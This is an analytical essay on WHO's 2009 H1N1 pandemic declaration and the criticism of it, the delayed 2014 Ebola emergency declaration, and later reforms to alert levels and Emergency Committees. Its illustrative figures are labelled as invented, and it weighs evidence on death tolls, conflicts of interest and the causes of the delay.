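But the committee criticized WHO for changing its web pages without notice or explanation, which invited suspicion, and then for being reluctant to admit its part in the confusion. Governments had good reason to be confused, because in April 2009 WHO's website described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, and seven weeks later WHO announced that one had begun.

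### The charge that WHO overstated the danger

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of overestimating the pandemic at the outset and later refusing to revise its view. Some of the most alarming forecasts came from national governments. Flynn reports that the British Department of Health at first told people to expect about 65,000 deaths, then cut the figure to 1,000 at the beginning of 2010. By January the department had recorded 360 deaths.

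WHO's own statements about severity were much calmer. On 11 May it wrote that, outside Mexico, the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people. Two days before the declaration, its influenza chief, Keiji Fukuda, told journalists that phase 6 would mean wider spread, not more serious illness. Chan said on 11 June that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity, at least in its early days, and that most patients would recover without treatment.

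WHO published an estimate that two billion people were likely to catch the virus. In an interview for *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a joint investigation by the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the risk researcher Gerd Gigerenzer said this estimate had no scientific basis. He added that WHO kept it even after a winter in Australia and New Zealand in which only one or two people in 1,000 were infected. That comparison is probably unfair to WHO, because a figure so low must largely reflect laboratory-confirmed cases, and most people with mild influenza never get tested.

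Fineberg's committee argued that critics should judge WHO by what it knew at the time. Of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill and 41 percent of those died, which is about 24 deaths, or nearly 3 percent of the patients in hospital. Nobody knew how many people had caught the virus without needing a hospital. The virus killed about one in 400 of those infected if the 899 patients came from 9,000 infections, but about one in 40,000 if they came from 900,000. Early in an outbreak doctors mostly see the worst cases, so a new disease tends to look deadlier than it is.

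The committee said that severity remained very uncertain through the middle months of 2009, and that governments had to order vaccine before it became clear. This is a good defence of the decision in June, but it does less to justify WHO staying at phase 6 until 10 August 2010, long after most governments could see that few people were dying. When Flynn asked why WHO had stayed there, Fukuda replied that he would rather see a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine than a severe one with too little. The cost-loss rule supports that view for vaccine orders in the summer of 2009, but it hardly explains keeping the highest alert into the following summer. A better explanation is that the phases could not show that a widespread virus was mild.

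The committee also criticised WHO for ending its regular press conferences on the pandemic after declaring phase 6, and for never producing a consistent measure of severity. It recommended that WHO keep defining a pandemic by its spread but assess severity separately, using figures such as hospital admissions and deaths. WHO would publish each assessment and state how uncertain it was. It could practise making these assessments on ordinary influenza every year.

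### The charge that industry influenced the decision

Cohen and Carter examined the experts who had advised WHO on pandemics over the previous decade. In 2004, WHO published guidance advising countries considering antiviral drugs that they would need to stockpile them in advance. Fred Hayden, who wrote the guidance, confirmed to the journalists that Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. WHO did not mention these payments in the guidance, and Chan's office later refused to release the experts' declarations of interest.

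WHO also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's 16 members secret, except for the chairman's, saying it wanted to protect them from outside influence. The journalists identified three other members. One had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from the vaccine maker GlaxoSmithKline in 2009. The other two worked for public institutes in Britain and Japan and reported no personal conflicts of interest.

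Chan replied in a letter that commercial interests had not entered her decisions "for one second", according to *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010). The science journalist Declan Butler also sided with WHO in *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, dismissing the idea that the two investigations had exposed a major scandal.

Fineberg's committee found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, none of which seemed serious enough to exclude them. But Fineberg's committee thought WHO had been wrong to keep the members' names secret for so long, which made people think that WHO had something to hide. WHO usually withholds experts' names only until the end of a consultation, which often lasts a day, but the Emergency Committee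 served for more than 15 months.

WHO published the names and interests in August 2010. In a Parliamentary Assembly press release (PACE, 2010), Flynn welcomed this but again called for greater transparency. The reviewers recommended that WHO disclose members' interests when it proposes to appoint them, set clear standards for disqualifying people, and appoint an ethics officer.

Some critics also doubted that the review was independent. Cohen and Carter found that 13 of its 29 members were on the roster from which WHO picks its Emergency Committees. One of them, John Mackenzie, had chaired the committee under review, and he resigned from the review before it finished. According to CIDRAP News' *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011), the reviewers heard from some of WHO's toughest critics and released a preview of their findings for public comment.

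A lack of incriminating documents can't rule out bias, since an expert who takes a company's money may sincerely come to share its views. The timing is stronger evidence against bias, because a committee that wanted to help vaccine makers would have had good reason to recommend phase 6 early, and WHO took six weeks to get there from phase 5. The most troubling payments that Cohen and Carter found were connected with advice on antiviral drugs five years earlier. Those payments are good grounds for doubting that advice, but weak evidence about the 2009 declaration.

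### The charge that governments wasted money on vaccine

Some European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers, many of them in 2006 and 2007, after a scare over bird flu. These contracts took effect when WHO declared a pandemic (phase 6), which triggered large purchases. A BMJ editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, cited a JP Morgan estimate that companies had made $7 billion to $10 billion from the vaccines.

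France is the clearest case of waste in Flynn's report. It ordered 94 million doses and cancelled 50 million of them. By March 2010 it had vaccinated 5.7 million people and still had 25 million doses that would expire at the end of the year. The vaccines cost €365 million, or about €64 for each person vaccinated.

Three things went wrong for countries like France. The first doses took five months to arrive, so governments had to order before they knew how dangerous the virus was. They also expected each person to need two doses, but tests later showed that one was usually enough, so they needed only half as much vaccine. By the time vaccine was plentiful, many people no longer wanted it.

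Poland did not buy large stocks of vaccine. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, had set aside money to vaccinate a high-risk group of two million, but she refused the companies' terms, under which the government would accept full responsibility for side effects and pay up to three times the price of seasonal vaccine. Poland saved money because the virus was mild, but that doesn't show it made the better decision. If the virus had been deadlier, Poland's high-risk population would have been unvaccinated.

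Fineberg's committee reviewed WHO rather than national governments and did not assess whether the response was worth its cost. It therefore largely did not answer the charge of waste, though it noted how little anyone knew when vaccine orders were due. It was more concerned about countries that had too little vaccine. WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but disputes over liability and a lack of advance agreements delayed them.

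### How many people died

By 25 April 2010 WHO had counted just over 17,900 laboratory-confirmed deaths. That count leaves out the many people who died of influenza without being tested, especially in poor countries. Critics nevertheless often cited such figures as evidence that the pandemic had been mild.

Later American estimates show that the count of confirmed deaths left out many others. In August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. Fineberg's committee reports that the middle and top of that range were five times too high, which implies about 12,000 deaths and at most about 18,000. The United States has less than a twentieth of the world's population, yet 12,000 is two thirds of the confirmed total worldwide.

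In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues published the best-known worldwide estimate, about 280,000 deaths in the first year, with a range of roughly 150,000 to 575,000. The central figure is about 16 times the number of confirmed deaths.

| Influenza | Estimated deaths worldwide |
|---|---|
| **Pandemic of 1918–19** | 20–50 million |
| **Pandemic of 1957–58** | 1–4 million |
| **Pandemic of 1968–69** | 1–4 million |
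| **Seasonal influenza, each year** | 250,000–500,000 |
| **Pandemic of 2009, first year** | 150,000–575,000 |

The pandemic therefore killed about as many people as seasonal influenza does in an ordinary year, but the people it killed were much younger. In the United States, 87 percent of those who died were under 65. Compared with a typical influenza season, the risk of death was 7 times as high for children and 12 times as high for adults of working age. The pandemic looks considerably worse when judged by years of life lost than by number of deaths.

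### Effects on vaccination and trust

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe feared that people would lose confidence in health authorities and ignore their advice in a worse pandemic. Flynn reports that even in this pandemic, only about 10 percent of the population had been vaccinated by December 2009 in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom.

That figure is a poor measure of the damage WHO did to its credibility. Supplies were short at first, many people worried about side effects, and someone who expects a mild illness has less reason to be vaccinated even if they trust WHO completely. Most of the public criticism of WHO also came later.

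French surveys provide more direct evidence of a change in attitudes. Patrick Peretti-Watel and colleagues found that the share of adults unfavourable to vaccination in general rose from about 10 percent in 2005 to 38 percent in 2010. But France ran an unusually large and unpopular vaccination campaign between the two surveys, so they cannot show how much of the change was due to WHO's declaration, to the French government or to fears about the vaccine itself. They also measured attitudes to vaccines, whereas WHO's credibility depends mostly on whether governments believe its next declaration.

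### What WHO certified and what people heard

The pandemic declaration was a true alarm by WHO's own criterion. Phase 6 required sustained outbreaks in at least three countries across two regions, and the virus eventually reached more than 214 countries and territories. If anything, WHO declared the pandemic late. The PHEIC was also justified, since a new virus was spreading between countries and the first recommendations placed little burden on governments. WHO asked them to watch for unusual illness and advised against closing borders.

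Many people understood the declaration as a warning of a deadly pandemic, and in that sense it was a false alarm. They had good reasons for understanding it that way. WHO's website had described pandemics as enormously lethal, and governments had spent a decade planning for a bird flu that killed about 60 percent of confirmed patients. Phase 6 was also the highest level on the scale, which most people expect to mean the greatest danger. Klaus Stoehr, who had led WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, said that the plans had always assumed a severe emergency. He thought in hindsight that WHO had not needed to move to phase 6 so early.

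Chan and Fukuda tried to correct the impression by saying that the pandemic was moderate. Their statements could influence listeners, but had no effect on contracts that came into force at phase 6. Many national plans also failed to take severity into account. WHO had confirmed that the virus was spreading, and governments had arranged in advance to treat that finding as proof of a catastrophe. Much of the fault therefore lay with the people who wrote the triggers, although WHO had encouraged them to build their plans around its phases.

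A contract that required evidence of severity as well as spread would have saved France a lot of money in 2009. But severity was still unclear well after the deadline for ordering vaccine, and doses took five months to arrive. In a pandemic as deadly as that of 1918, this condition could have left France waiting for evidence while other countries received the first doses. A government could instead reserve vaccine at phase 6 and pay for the right to cancel most of the order once it knew how dangerous the virus was.

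## Why the 2014 Ebola declaration came late

In 2009 WHO, under Director-General Margaret Chan, declared an international emergency two days after laboratories found the same new influenza virus in patients from Mexico and California. In 2014, still under Chan, it took 138 days to declare one for Ebola, which had killed about two thirds of the people known to have caught it in earlier outbreaks.

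### From the first infections to the declaration

The best sources for what happened inside WHO are *Emails* (Cheng and Satter, 2015), an Associated Press investigation based on internal messages and memos, and *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017), a historian's study that adds interviews with people who fought the epidemic. The count for 8 August comes from *The Law of Responsibility and the World Health Organisation* (Eccleston-Turner and McArdle). The last two rows draw on *Projected Treatment Capacity Needs in Sierra Leone* and *"Disease X" and prevention policies*.

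| Date | Event | Cases and deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **December 2013** | The epidemic begins in Guinea | Unknown |
| **22–23 March 2014** | A laboratory in Lyon identifies Ebola, and WHO announces the outbreak | 111 suspected cases and 79 deaths by 24 March |
| **Mid-April** | WHO staff in Africa ask Geneva for help | At least 100 deaths in Guinea |
| **Mid-May** | WHO reports that the outbreak is slowing | At most 50 new cases a week in Guinea |
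| **4–10 June** | Staff in Africa propose declaring a PHEIC, and officials in Geneva advise against it | About 425 cases, the previous record for an Ebola outbreak |
| **20 July** | A sick traveller from Liberia lands in Lagos, Nigeria | More than 250 new cases a week by the end of July |
| **8 August** | Chan declares a PHEIC | 1,779 cases and nearly 1,000 deaths |
| **3 December** | The epidemic continues | Over 17,000 cases and 6,000 deaths |
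| **2016** | The epidemic ends | About 28,600 cases and 11,325 deaths |

After many health workers at a hospital in Guinea's capital, Conakry, had been exposed to the virus, Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, wrote in April that staff were seeing only the tip of an iceberg. He asked for half a dozen experienced responders under the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT". Another official, Stella Chungong, warned that month that cases were appearing out of nowhere and called for a drastic change of course. Earlier in April, a WHO spokesman had told reporters that this outbreak was no different from previous ones.

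On 4 June a WHO scientist, Lucien Manga, told Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Briand replied that a declaration would not help control the epidemic and might hurt the countries involved. Six days later she, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent Chan a memo. They wrote that cases might soon appear in three more countries, but that declaring an emergency, or even convening the Emergency Committee, "could be seen as a hostile act".

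### How long each part of the delay lasted

Ebola went undetected in Guinea for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in December the first infection occurred. Doctors at first mistook it for Lassa fever or cholera, according to *A rapid risk analysis tool to prioritise response to infectious disease outbreaks*. The mistake was easy to make because the strain in Guinea mostly caused diarrhoea and hiccups rather than the bleeding Ebola is known for. The virus later spread in Sierra Leone for at least four weeks before anyone recognised a case there. The only laboratory in the border region that could test for Ebola had been set up to study Lassa fever.

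The decision delay lasted almost 20 weeks, from 23 March to 8 August. Reported cases grew 16-fold in that time, doubling about every five weeks on average.

The response delay is harder to measure because help arrived gradually. *Harnessing Case Isolation and Ring Vaccination to Control Ebola*, a modelling study, estimates that control efforts were first scaled up on 5 September in Liberia and 8 October in Sierra Leone, four and nine weeks after the declaration. By these figures, the decision delay was about half of the total delay.

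Some of those 20 weeks may have been reasonable, and critics disagree about when WHO should have acted. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that the outbreak met the legal criteria for a PHEIC in March. According to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, the outbreak's scale became clear in May or June. The decision delay was about nine weeks, counting from the proposal of 4 June.

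The cost-loss rule helps to judge whether an emergency should have been declared in March. None of about two dozen earlier outbreaks had infected more than 425 people, so past experience alone might suggest a 4 percent chance of a regional catastrophe. With the 5 percent threshold used in earlier examples, a certifier could narrowly justify waiting. But a memo of 25 March recorded that the virus was new to Guinea, that health workers were dying and that reports of infections had come from Liberia and Sierra Leone. If such signs are three times as likely in an outbreak that will become a regional catastrophe as in one that won't, the probability rises to 11 percent. The percentages and the ratio are invented, but they show that a declaration in March was defensible, though not obviously right. By June the outbreak had matched the record of 425 cases and was spreading in three countries, which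 makes waiting much harder to defend.

### What the inquiries found

Four panels reviewed the response, and *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* reports that all four considered WHO's slowness a significant reason for the failure to contain the outbreak. Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, chaired the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, which called the delays in declaring a PHEIC "significant and unjustifiable". The panel found that Chan and her staff lacked independence and courage in the early months, and that WHO's culture discouraged staff from challenging their superiors. It thought that some had hoped to manage the crisis through good diplomacy.

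The panel could not say whether senior leaders had not received warnings from experienced staff or had not grasped their significance. Part of the answer is clear from the memo of 10 June, which was addressed to Chan herself. By then senior officials knew that the virus might reach more countries, but they still advised against a declaration.

A panel from Harvard and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine also criticised senior officials in Geneva. According to Honigsbaum, it blamed the slow response on confusion about who was responsible for what, both within WHO and between WHO and its member states, rather than on any one person. The panel proposed ten reforms.

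WHO defended itself by separating the declaration from its work on the ground. It told the Associated Press that it had mounted a strong response as soon as it learned that the disease was Ebola. By mid-April it was coordinating some 65 foreign experts in Guinea, compared with the two to five it had usually sent to earlier outbreaks. Chan said that the first sign of a possible global emergency came in late July, when the traveller reached Lagos. That is hard to reconcile with a memo that had warned her six weeks earlier of further international spread.

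### Whether criticism over 2009 made WHO hesitate

A common explanation is that complaints about the 2009 pandemic had made WHO afraid of raising another false alarm. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel listed this among the causes, but only in half a sentence and with no document or interview to support it. CMAJ gave it more emphasis when reporting the panel's findings, describing WHO as "smarting" from the criticism.

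Circumstantial evidence also suggests that the dispute over the 2009 declaration may have contributed to the delay. Chan and Fukuda had both publicly defended that declaration, so they knew from experience the harm a disputed alarm could do. Five years later, Fukuda helped write the memo advising Chan against declaring an emergency over Ebola.

But the evidence against attributing the delay to the criticism over 2009 is at least as good. Cheng and Satter list the reasons officials gave one another for not declaring an emergency, and that criticism is not among them. The panel's first report, *Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (WHO, 2015), named four causes of the delay: a late understanding of the outbreak, unreliable reporting, poor flow of information within WHO and difficult negotiations with countries. It did not mention 2009 either.

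Chan also declared a PHEIC over polio in May 2014, during the Ebola delay. A general fear of declaring emergencies should have held her back then too. The comparison isn't perfect, because WHO had spent decades trying to eradicate polio and had a vaccine ready, so that declaration carried less risk of embarrassment. But an Ebola declaration should have been less likely to draw the complaint many critics made in 2009, that governments had wasted money on vaccine, because there was no licensed Ebola vaccine to buy.

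The explanation could still be right. Officials seldom write down that they are afraid of criticism, and the journalists published only extracts from the documents. The panel wrote its first report before visiting the affected countries and WHO's Africa office, so it may have learned about the influence of the 2009 pandemic later.

Honigsbaum suggests that the criticism of 2009 had a less direct influence. After 2009 WHO introduced a system for grading its response to emergencies, partly to make its decisions more transparent and avoid similar accusations. In April 2014 it placed Ebola in grade 2, which signalled "moderate" consequences and allowed it to send more help without alarming Guinea's trading partners. If this is right, the criticism may have delayed the declaration by leading WHO to create a less alarming alternative, even if no official feared a repeat of 2009. *Lack of Cultural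 Competency* likewise argues that the reaction to 2009 hastened WHO's retreat from fighting outbreaks to issuing guidelines. Both arguments are interpretations that don't rest on any official's own account of the decision.

### Fear of harming the affected countries

The best-documented reason is concern for the economies of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Briand wrote in June that declaring a PHEIC would oblige WHO to make recommendations that could hurt a country without improving public health. She later told the Associated Press that a declaration was like a death warrant for a developing country. Officials also worried about interfering with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca that October.

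The fear of restrictions proved justified. After the declaration, more than 40 countries restricted travel or trade beyond what WHO had advised. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that these measures caused severe economic harm and kept out staff and supplies.

In terms of the cost-loss rule, the officials thought that C was high, and that L was close to zero because a declaration would not prevent much harm. If those values had been correct, the officials would have been right to stay silent however certain they were of the danger. But their estimate of L was weak, because an epidemic also damages an economy, and foreign mining workers were leaving before WHO had declared anything. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease expert at the University of Minnesota, compared the officials to someone who won't call the fire brigade because the engines might disturb the neighbours.

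### Deference to governments

The words "hostile act" show that officials feared offending governments as well as harming them. WHO relied on those governments for access and information. Guinea's health ministry shared only confirmed cases, leaving out suspected and probable ones. Pierre Formenty, WHO's leading Ebola expert, wrote in a trip report that the ministry did this to reassure foreigners working in the mining industry. A Guinean government spokesman denied that officials had ever hidden the scale of the outbreak.

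When WHO published figures that differed from Guinea's, the government complained publicly, and WHO sent Briand to ask for more openness. Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO employee who served on the Ebola Emergency Committee, said WHO tended to reward staff who deferred to local authorities.

### Budget cuts and competing emergencies

WHO was also short of money. Its outbreak department shrank by about 20 percent in 2013, and it had no core funds set aside for emergencies. At a meeting on 2 June the scientist Stéphane Hugonnet warned that WHO was "overwhelmed with outbreaks", which at the time included polio and MERS.

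Budget cuts can explain why WHO sent too few experienced people and why information reached Geneva slowly, but they do much less to explain the June decision. Staff had already proposed a declaration to senior officials. A declaration is also one way WHO can persuade governments to send money, so a small budget arguably gives it more reason to declare early.

### A misread lull

Reported cases fell in the second half of April. Liberia had no new cases between 9 April and the end of May. Pierre Rollin, an Ebola expert from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), returned from Guinea in May believing that the outbreak had peaked. His conclusion was understandable, because earlier outbreaks had usually ended once hospitals isolated patients and health workers traced their contacts. WHO's network of outside experts wound down its work.

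The fall in cases was probably misleading. Many families distrusted the foreign medical teams and hid their sick. Armand Sprecher, a doctor with the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), later recalled that a treatment centre in southern Guinea was admitting only a few patients, who arrived close to death. He said he would have expected many admissions and few confirmed cases at the end of a real outbreak. Formenty had also noticed that patients in Conakry had no known link to earlier cases, which meant that part of the epidemic was hidden.

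A detection method such as CUSUM would have led to the same mistake if given the same counts. Weeks with few reported cases are evidence against an emergency only if the count would have risen as the emergency grew, and these counts depended on sick people coming forward. The expert network normally stayed until 42 days, or two incubation periods, had passed without a case, according to David Heymann, who helped to design it, but Guinea never reached that point.

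The lull in cases is a good explanation for the inaction in late April and May, and excuses much of it. But it cannot explain the decision of 10 June, because cases were rising again by then.

### The committee that never met

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel partly blamed the rules, under which Chan could only declare a PHEIC or not declare one, and proposed an intermediate level of alert. Chatham House disagreed, arguing that she could have alerted governments just by convening the Emergency Committee. It complained that the panel had not explained why she didn't.

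The June memo at least partly explains the delay, because it shows that the obstacle then was more political than legal. Officials thought that even convening the committee might look hostile. Chatham House was right that Chan had this milder option, but her advisers seem to have considered it nearly as provocative as a declaration.

The evidence for the different explanations varies a good deal in quality:

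| Explanation | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| **Criticism over 2009** | The panel names it as a factor | That it influenced the decision in June |
| **Harm to economies** | Officials gave it as a reason at the time | That it mattered more than other reasons |
| **Deference to governments** | The memo calls a declaration a possible "hostile act" | That staff stayed silent to protect their careers |
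| **Budget cuts** | The outbreak department shrank by about a fifth | That a better-funded WHO would have declared sooner |
| **Misread lull** | WHO and CDC experts thought the outbreak was ending | That WHO would have declared in May with better data |
| **Unused committee** | It did not meet on Ebola until August | That an earlier meeting would have led to a declaration |

Poor data and the lull mainly delayed WHO's recognition of how bad the epidemic was. Concerns about economies and governments delayed the declaration after staff had recognised this. Criticism over 2009 may have added to WHO's reluctance, but those concerns are enough to explain it.

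### What an earlier declaration would have changed

Only about 6 percent of the epidemic's reported cases had occurred by 8 August, so in principle many cases could still have been prevented. *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone* (Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues, 2015) gives the most useful estimate of the benefit of acting faster. It examines the more than 2,700 treatment and isolation beds that governments and charities opened in the country.

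Their model works as follows:

1. An infected person becomes infectious after an average of 9.4 days and, if nobody isolates them, stays infectious for 10.9 days.
2. Sixty percent of these people seek care. If a bed is free, they stop infecting others in the community.
3. The rate of transmission outside the centres can also change over time, to allow for safer burials and more cautious behaviour.
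4. After fitting the model to weekly cases in 12 districts, the researchers ran it again without the beds, and then with the same beds four weeks earlier.

Without the beds, Sierra Leone would have had 56,600 more cases by 2 February 2015 (95 percent interval 48,300 to 84,500). Opening them four weeks earlier would have prevented a further 12,500 cases and, at the fatality rate of about 70 percent that the researchers cite, nearly 9,000 deaths.

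The figure of 12,500 deserves some caution. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* reports just over 8,000 confirmed and probable cases in the country by mid-January 2015. If those were 60 percent of the total, there were between 13,000 and 14,000 cases, and by that figure a four-week head start would have prevented nearly all of them. With cases doubling every five weeks, it should prevent somewhat less than half. The results also depend heavily on how many cases went unreported. Kucharski and colleagues estimated that the beds prevented 29,200 cases if 40 percent of infected people sought care and were counted, and 148,000 if 80 percent did.

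A study of Liberia likewise found large benefits within weeks. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* estimates that there would have been 9,097 more cases by 31 October 2014 if no patients had entered treatment units or community care settings from 23 September. It estimates the actual total at 6,218.

These studies estimate the effect of beds, but WHO could only have made its declaration earlier. If WHO had accepted the proposal of 4 June and the beds had followed the declaration at the same interval, they would have opened nine weeks earlier. Cases were doubling every five weeks, so the epidemic would have been between a third and a quarter of the size it was when the beds actually opened. This is probably close to the most that an earlier declaration could have achieved.

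Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, doubted that an earlier declaration would have achieved much. He said that people had reacted to the declaration by restricting travel instead of sending staff and money. Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO representative in the Democratic Republic of Congo, thought that an earlier alarm would have saved lives. Eccleston-Turner and McArdle cite work showing that donations, technical help and military assistance began only after the declaration.

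That sequence does not prove that the declaration brought the help, because several frightening events happened at about the same time. The traveller reached Lagos on 20 July, and the first of two infected American missionaries returned home in early August. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* argues that governments finally mobilised because they realised Ebola could spread beyond Africa. The main commitments came in September, when the UN Security Council called the epidemic a threat to peace and security and the United States decided to send about 3,000 troops. A declaration in June, before the Lagos case, might have led countries to impose the travel bans without sending troops.

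Two smaller outbreaks in 2014 also suggest that local capacity matters more than a formal alarm. The traveller infected 19 people in Nigeria, where health workers traced their contacts and stopped the spread. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which had long experience of Ebola, ended a separate outbreak of 66 cases within three months. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone lacked that capacity, so they depended on outside help and had more to lose from a late declaration. An earlier declaration would have helped them only if it had brought beds and staff, and nobody had arranged in advance for a PHEIC to do that.

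### Whether WHO was legally responsible

Eccleston-Turner and McArdle argue that WHO had a duty under international law to declare a PHEIC in good time, breached that duty by delaying, and is therefore responsible for the consequences. WHO can be held responsible for its own wrongful acts, they say, because it is a legal person separate from its member states, with its own governing bodies and the power to join treaties.

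The second step is the difficult one because no text states such a duty. They derive it from WHO's constitution, which makes WHO the coordinating authority on international health and gives it the function of advancing work to eradicate epidemics, from a 2012 agreement with the African Union about containing outbreaks, and from the word "shall" in the International Health Regulations. But the Regulations require the Director-General to determine *whether* an event is a PHEIC, not to conclude that it is one. The constitutional functions are so broad that almost any slow action by WHO might breach them.

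Eccleston-Turner and McArdle would judge whether a declaration was timely by what was reasonable in the circumstances, not by a fixed deadline. They acknowledge substantial problems in applying the law of responsibility to WHO. A court would have to decide how much weight to give the lull in May and the harm that travel bans could do. It would probably find the delay easier to condemn in the nine weeks after 4 June than in the ten weeks before.

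Making WHO legally responsible for late declarations would also push a Director-General who wanted to avoid blame to adopt a lower threshold for declaring emergencies. It would do little to reduce the fear of travel bans, which hurt the affected countries whether or not WHO is liable.

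## Whether graded alerts and faster declarations solve the problem

Reformers proposed two main remedies after the 2014 delay. WHO could have more than one level of alarm, to draw attention to an outbreak without declaring a full emergency, or it could declare sooner. Member states have since changed the levels, and the Director-General has tried declaring very quickly. In May 2026 he declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo three days after a laboratory identified the virus, and six months later about 5,400 people had died.

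### The case for an intermediate alert

A yes-or-no alarm sets one threshold for responses that should have different ones. The table shows three responses to an outbreak, with invented costs and benefits.

| Response | Cost | Loss prevented if the emergency is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Send investigators** | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| **Open treatment centres** | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| **Close schools and markets** | 10 | 20 | 50% |
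| **All three together** | 11.1 | 35 | 32% |

If a single alarm triggers all three responses, the certifier should raise it when the probability reaches 32 percent. The certifier will then raise no alarm at 15 percent, even though investigators and treatment centres would be worthwhile. At 40 percent the alarm will close schools, even though closing them at that probability does more harm than good on average. With three alert levels, each response could have its own threshold.

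The idea of an intermediate alert level has returned after several outbreaks. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel proposed one in 2015, as did a second review of the Ebola response in 2016. In January 2020, some members of the Emergency Committee on Covid-19 objected to having only two choices, and the committee asked WHO to consider a level in between.

The 2014 record is also the best reason to doubt that an intermediate level would help. WHO already had grades for its own response, and officials put Ebola in the middle grade. An official who fears offending a government can choose the middle level and feel that they have acted. A finance minister asked for money at that level can fairly reply that WHO itself does not think the outbreak is an emergency. A milder alert would not necessarily prevent travel bans either, since governments impose them out of fear of the disease and can do so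 at any level.

More levels also give committees more boundaries to argue about. If cases double every ten days, an outbreak may pass through the middle level while a committee is still discussing whether that level has been reached. Levels are useful only if they are based on the right criteria, and the six influenza phases used in 2009 did not account for severity.

WHO already gives graded information alongside its yes-or-no declarations. In *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), a statement on the Congo outbreak, WHO rated the risk as very high for Congo, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low for the rest of the world. An intermediate alert would add little to this unless somebody had agreed to act when WHO raised it, so the argument for one is mostly an argument for attaching money and staff to it in advance.

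### The level that member states added

WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. Drafts had included an early alert below the PHEIC, but the final text added a level above it, the *pandemic emergency*. This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that also meets four conditions:

1. It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
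2. It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The words "high risk" allow the Director-General to declare an emergency as a precaution, before hospitals are full. But all four conditions must hold, so the declaration needs evidence for more claims than a PHEIC does.

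The new level would have been most useful in 2009, because its second and third conditions concern the harm a disease does. Governments could have tied their vaccine contracts to it, though they would still have had to order doses before they knew how severe the disease was.

For an outbreak like that of 2014 the amendment does little, because WHO was then reluctant to declare even a PHEIC, the level below. It may make things slightly worse. The PHEIC used to be the strongest alarm in the Regulations, but in a briefing published by WHO (2026) the Director-General called the pandemic emergency "the new and highest classification". A government that does not want to pay can now point out that WHO has not used its highest alarm. Nobody has shown that governments reason this way, and there have been too few declarations under the new rules to tell.

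The practical effect of declaring a pandemic emergency will also depend on what other agreements require when one is declared. Member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, and manufacturers who join its system for sharing pathogens and benefits are to set aside part of their vaccine production for WHO in a pandemic emergency. Countries had hoped to finish negotiating that system before their assembly in May 2026, but allAfrica's *WHO Assembly Opens Under Shadow of Ebola, Hantavirus and Funding Cuts* reports that they did not.

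### Emergency Committees that held back

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus succeeded Margaret Chan as Director-General in 2017. Each time he declared a PHEIC before 2026, he first consulted an Emergency Committee, and three of those committees were reluctant.

| Outbreak | Committee's advice | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| **Ebola in Congo** | Against in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019; in favour in July 2019 | 17 July 2019 |
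| **Covid-19** | Divided on 22 and 23 January 2020; in favour a week later | 30 January 2020 |
| **Mpox** | Against in June 2022; divided in July 2022 | 23 July 2022 |

The Ebola outbreak began in North Kivu, a province in eastern Congo, in August 2018. By the committee's third meeting it had killed more than 1,300 people, and a five-year-old boy and his grandmother had died of it in Uganda. The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said the committee saw "really nothing to gain" from a declaration and "potentially a lot to lose". Officials advising Chan in June 2014 had reasoned similarly.

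The argument was stronger in 2019 than in 2014, because responders were already at work in North Kivu and had an effective vaccine, so a declaration had less to start. But Jeremy Farrar, then director of the medical research charity Wellcome, thought a declaration would have brought political support, better security and more money, all of which the response lacked. More than half of the outbreak's roughly 2,300 deaths had occurred by that meeting.

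The committee also said that the outbreak did not meet all the criteria for a PHEIC, which was hard to reconcile with two deaths across a border. It appears to have let its view of the consequences of a declaration influence its finding of fact. The Regulations leave some room for this by requiring the Director-General to consider the risk of interference with international traffic. But if a committee declines to call an event an emergency because the label would do harm, governments cannot tell whether a later "no" means that the danger is small or that an announcement would be unhelpful.

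The committee split almost evenly over Covid-19, and Tedros waited a week before declaring a PHEIC. Between 23 and 30 January 2020, confirmed cases rose from under 600 to nearly 8,000, partly because China was testing more people. A week's delay is serious at that rate of growth. Yet most governments did little in the weeks after the declaration, and many acted only in March, when Tedros began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a term that had no legal force at the time. An earlier PHEIC would have helped only countries that were ready to act on it.

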